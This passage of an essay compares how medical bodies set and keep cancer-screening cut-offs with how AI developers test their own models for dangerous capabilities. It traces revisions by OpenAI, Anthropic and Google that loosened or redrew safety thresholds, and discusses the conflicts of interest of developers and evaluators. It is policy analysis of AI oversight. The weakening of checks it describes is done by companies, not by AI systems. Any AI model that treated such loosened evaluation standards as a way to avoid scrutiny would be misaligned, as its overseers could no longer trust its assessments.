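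Guideline writers try to limit such conflicts by separating roles. AuntMinnie's *ACS revises process for cancer screening guidance* describes how the American Cancer Society assigned the writing to a single group of generalists, with specialists only advising. The Cancer Letter's *In the 90s, Barry Kramer persuaded NCI...* (2026) recounts how Barnett Kramer, a doctor at the US government's National Cancer Institute, persuaded it in the 1990s to go further and leave screening guidelines to the prevention task force.

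In AI, the same company often builds the model, tests it, interprets the result and earns money from releasing it. The company usually gains when a test is negative, whereas a doctor who is paid for each operation gains when a test is positive. We would therefore expect prostate screening to lead to too much treatment, and AI testing to lead to too little action against dangerous capabilities.

This is only a tendency, because a developer also loses customers and reputation if its model causes a disaster, and it may enjoy the publicity of announcing that a model is dangerously powerful. Outside evaluators have interests too. An organisation that exists to study a danger may lose funding if the danger turns out to be small, and one that relies on a developer's goodwill may soften its criticism. Separating the roles would help with the developer's conflict of interest, but someone would still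 have to check the evaluators.

### Have the rules held?

A cut-off fixed in advance protects against wishful thinking only if people keep to it when the result is inconvenient. The PSA cut-off has been fairly stable. Most ERSPC centres used 3.0 ng/ml from 1996, and thirty years later the American Cancer Society uses the same figure for men under 70. Doctors have changed how they respond to a raised result much more than they have changed the cut-off.

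AI developers have sometimes kept their promises to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra before it was certain that the model had reached the Critical level, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without proof that the model needed them. But about a week before that release, in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with those protections so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

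Other revisions have loosened the rules or made them less definite:

- **OpenAI, April 2025.** The company stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of danger. It also said that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promised to announce this and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
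- **Anthropic, February 2026.** The company gave up its earlier promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. TIME reported the change in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).
- **Google, April 2026.** The company's framework now ties its main assessments to releases and significant gains in ability, not to every sixfold increase in effective compute.
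- **Anthropic, August 2026.** The company updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, two months after finding it hard to say whether a model had crossed the old one.

Not every change weakened the rules. Google added large-scale manipulation to its list of dangers in 2025, and Anthropic began publishing regular risk reports under its 2026 policy. Some of the old rules were also poor. For example, testing at every sixfold increase in computing power makes little sense if a model can gain a dangerous skill from better software.

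Medical bodies also change their advice. The American Cancer Society abandoned advice it had given for years, and the British committee dropped BRCA1 four months after proposing it. But the committee published its draft, took comments from people who disagreed and explained the change, and its members had no product waiting for approval. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate cancer* (2026) gives 2029 to 2030 as the expected date of the next review, and the government is paying to keep the model up to date until then.

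A developer may rewrite a threshold when its own model is close to crossing it. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the company has learned something about the danger or just wants to release the model. California's law helps a little. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change. A developer could remove much of the suspicion by judging its next model against both the old and new thresholds and publishing both results.
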